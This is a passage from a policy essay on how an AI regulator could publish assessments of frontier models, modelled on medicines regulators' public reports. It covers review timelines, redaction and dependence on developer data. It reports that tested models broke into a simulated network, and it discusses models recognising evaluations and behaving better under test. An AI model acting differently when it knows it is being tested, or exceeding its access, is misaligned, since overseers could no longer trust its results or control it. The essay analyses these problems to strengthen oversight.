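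Public sources aren't enough to complete the section on the balance of benefits and risks, because that balance depends heavily on how well the safeguards withstand people who repeatedly try to bypass them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes layers of protection, from sealed test environments during research to blocking and monitoring after release. A regulator would need records of how often each layer had failed.

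### Whether a review could keep up

Such reports would face several objections. Most of the replies are inferences from how medicines regulators work, and nobody has tested them on a frontier model.

The plainest objection is that a regulator's review could be too slow. OpenAI published five safety documents in 75 days in 2026. The GPT-6 Astra card came out on 3 September. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update on two other models, followed on 7 October, and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on a model called GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October. The GPT-Rosalind-6 addendum came out on 30 October and the GPT-6.2 card on 17 November. If a review of GPT-6 Astra had begun on 3 September and used all 180 days of EMA's future limit, it would end in March 2027, when customers might have stopped using the model.

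An AI regulator couldn't copy EMA's timetable, but it could still publish a similar report. Much of an EPAR covers factories, animal studies and years of patient data, which an AI assessment wouldn't contain. The regulator could also start before the model is finished. The FDA discusses a device with its maker from the design stage, and the Ada Lovelace Institute proposes that AI developers report to a regulator before and during training. Assessors who already knew the test plan might need weeks instead of months. The voluntary American review allows up to 30 days.

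The FDA lets makers of medical software agree in advance on a plan for small updates, which then need no new approval. An AI regulator could do the same and write a short supplement for such updates, keeping the full assessment for models that cross a threshold, such as a new "Critical" rating. This risks a problem that the Ada Lovelace Institute describes in the FDA's fast route for devices. A company can win clearance by showing that its device resembles an earlier one, which itself resembled an earlier one, so the latest device can differ greatly from anything the agency examined fully. Requiring a full assessment of every model in a series at least once a year would limit this problem.

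The reply is weaker if a developer changes a model every week without renaming it. The regulator would then have to monitor the product continuously, and any published report would describe a version that no longer existed. The report would still record what the regulator knew and accepted at the time.

The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that expensive approval could leave the market to a few large companies. A written assessment would add less to developers' costs than a new testing regime would, because developers already prepare Model Reports for the EU. Lawmakers could also exempt small companies, just as California exempts them from its main duties.

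### Findings too dangerous to publish

Medicines regulators can publish nearly all clinical results because readers can't use them to hurt anyone. But a detailed account of how a model helped plan a biological attack could be dangerous in itself. Publishing the test questions would also let developers train their models on the answers.

These are good reasons to withhold methods, but much weaker reasons to withhold results or the regulator's reasoning. The UK institute reported that OpenAI's models took over its network, but it didn't give readers instructions for doing so. EMA likewise removes manufacturing details but publishes its view of whether the company can make the product reliably. Some cases will be harder, such as when a safeguard has just failed and the developer hasn't repaired it. A short delay with a fixed end date would be better in those cases than permanent secrecy.

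Readers would still have to trust that the deletions were justified. The regulator could mark each one with a labelled box and a reason, and an independent official with access to the full text could review a sample and publish the result. EPARs suggest that editing needs as much attention as redaction, because the published reports don't mark what assessors cut when condensing their drafts.

### Tests that models may recognise

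The most serious objection is that AI tests may not measure what a regulator needs to know. Carpenter and Ezell point out that testers look for failures they have already imagined. Before the financial crisis of 2008, American officials ran stress tests on the large mortgage institutions but did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. AI testers face the same problem, and they also have to consider that a model, unlike a drug, may recognise a test and behave better in it than it would in ordinary use.

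Carpenter and Ezell raised the second problem as a concern in 2024, and OpenAI has since reported it as a finding in its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz expects tests to mislead more as models improve, and concludes that a model that only matches its predecessor's behaviour scores may be less safe than its predecessor. This is one commentator's reading, but it follows naturally from what OpenAI reported. OpenAI also warns in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

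A published assessment can stop people from reading too much into a bad test, though it can't fix the test. A model may act differently if it recognises that it is being tested, and this affects some results more than others. If a model breaks into a simulated network, it has shown that it can, whether or not it knew the network was simulated. If it behaves well for a week, it may have done so because it knew it was being tested. Assessors should therefore give much more weight to a test that finds a dangerous ability than to one that finds no dangerous tendency. They should also report how often the model seemed to recognise the test, as clinical trial investigators report whether patients guessed which treatment they were getting.

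A regulator this honest may often be unable to conclude that a model is safe. It might have to write that it found no reason to stop the release but could not rule one out. Supporters of approval gates answer that a regulator learns by deciding. The FDA's methods developed alongside the science of clinical trials over most of a century. Carpenter and Ezell accept the value of such learning but caution that the worst harms from AI may be hard to recover from. If so, a regulator can't count on improving its tests after the first disaster, as the FDA's predecessors did.

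### Dependence on developers and false reassurance

An AI regulator would rely on data from the companies it supervises, as EMA does, but it could repeat their tests more easily. EMA can't repeat a two-year trial in 1,800 patients, but GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run through the simulated network took less than six hours and cost about $50 in computing. Building such a test is expensive, and the regulator would need access to the model without its safeguards. With the test and that access, it could rerun a sample of the developer's most important tests and publish the two sets of results side by side. A developer that had submitted only its best run would risk exposure. The system card for GPT-6 Astra already includes outside evaluations by the UK institute and the testing group Apollo Research, according to OpenAI, so developers can evidently arrange this kind of access, but the law would have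 to guarantee it when they are unwilling.

The regulator could not learn everything by repeating tests, because only the developer knows what happened during training, how its staff use the model and how many customers have tried to abuse it. For this information, the regulator would depend on inspections, penalties for false statements and employees willing to speak up.

An official report might also make people feel safer than they should. The British test of an EMA summary gives this worry some support, because readers understood the committee's approval of the medicine far better than most of the other points. A developer could quote an AI regulator's conclusion in its advertising and leave out the doubts. Customers might also take a report as approval even if the regulator had no power to block the model.

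Better wording would reduce this risk but probably not remove it. The first lines of the summary could state whether anyone had the power to stop the release, which version the regulator assessed, and which serious risks it did not test. The law could forbid companies from calling an assessed model "approved". The regulator would also have to publish critical reports often enough for people to see that an assessment was not a formality.

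Developers' safety claims can also give false reassurance, and customers often have nothing else to read. But a careless official assessment could do more harm than a careless system card, because a government's name on a report would probably persuade more people than a company's. A regulator without the staff to challenge a developer's evidence would do better to publish a narrow report on tests it had run itself than a full assessment based on figures it could not check.
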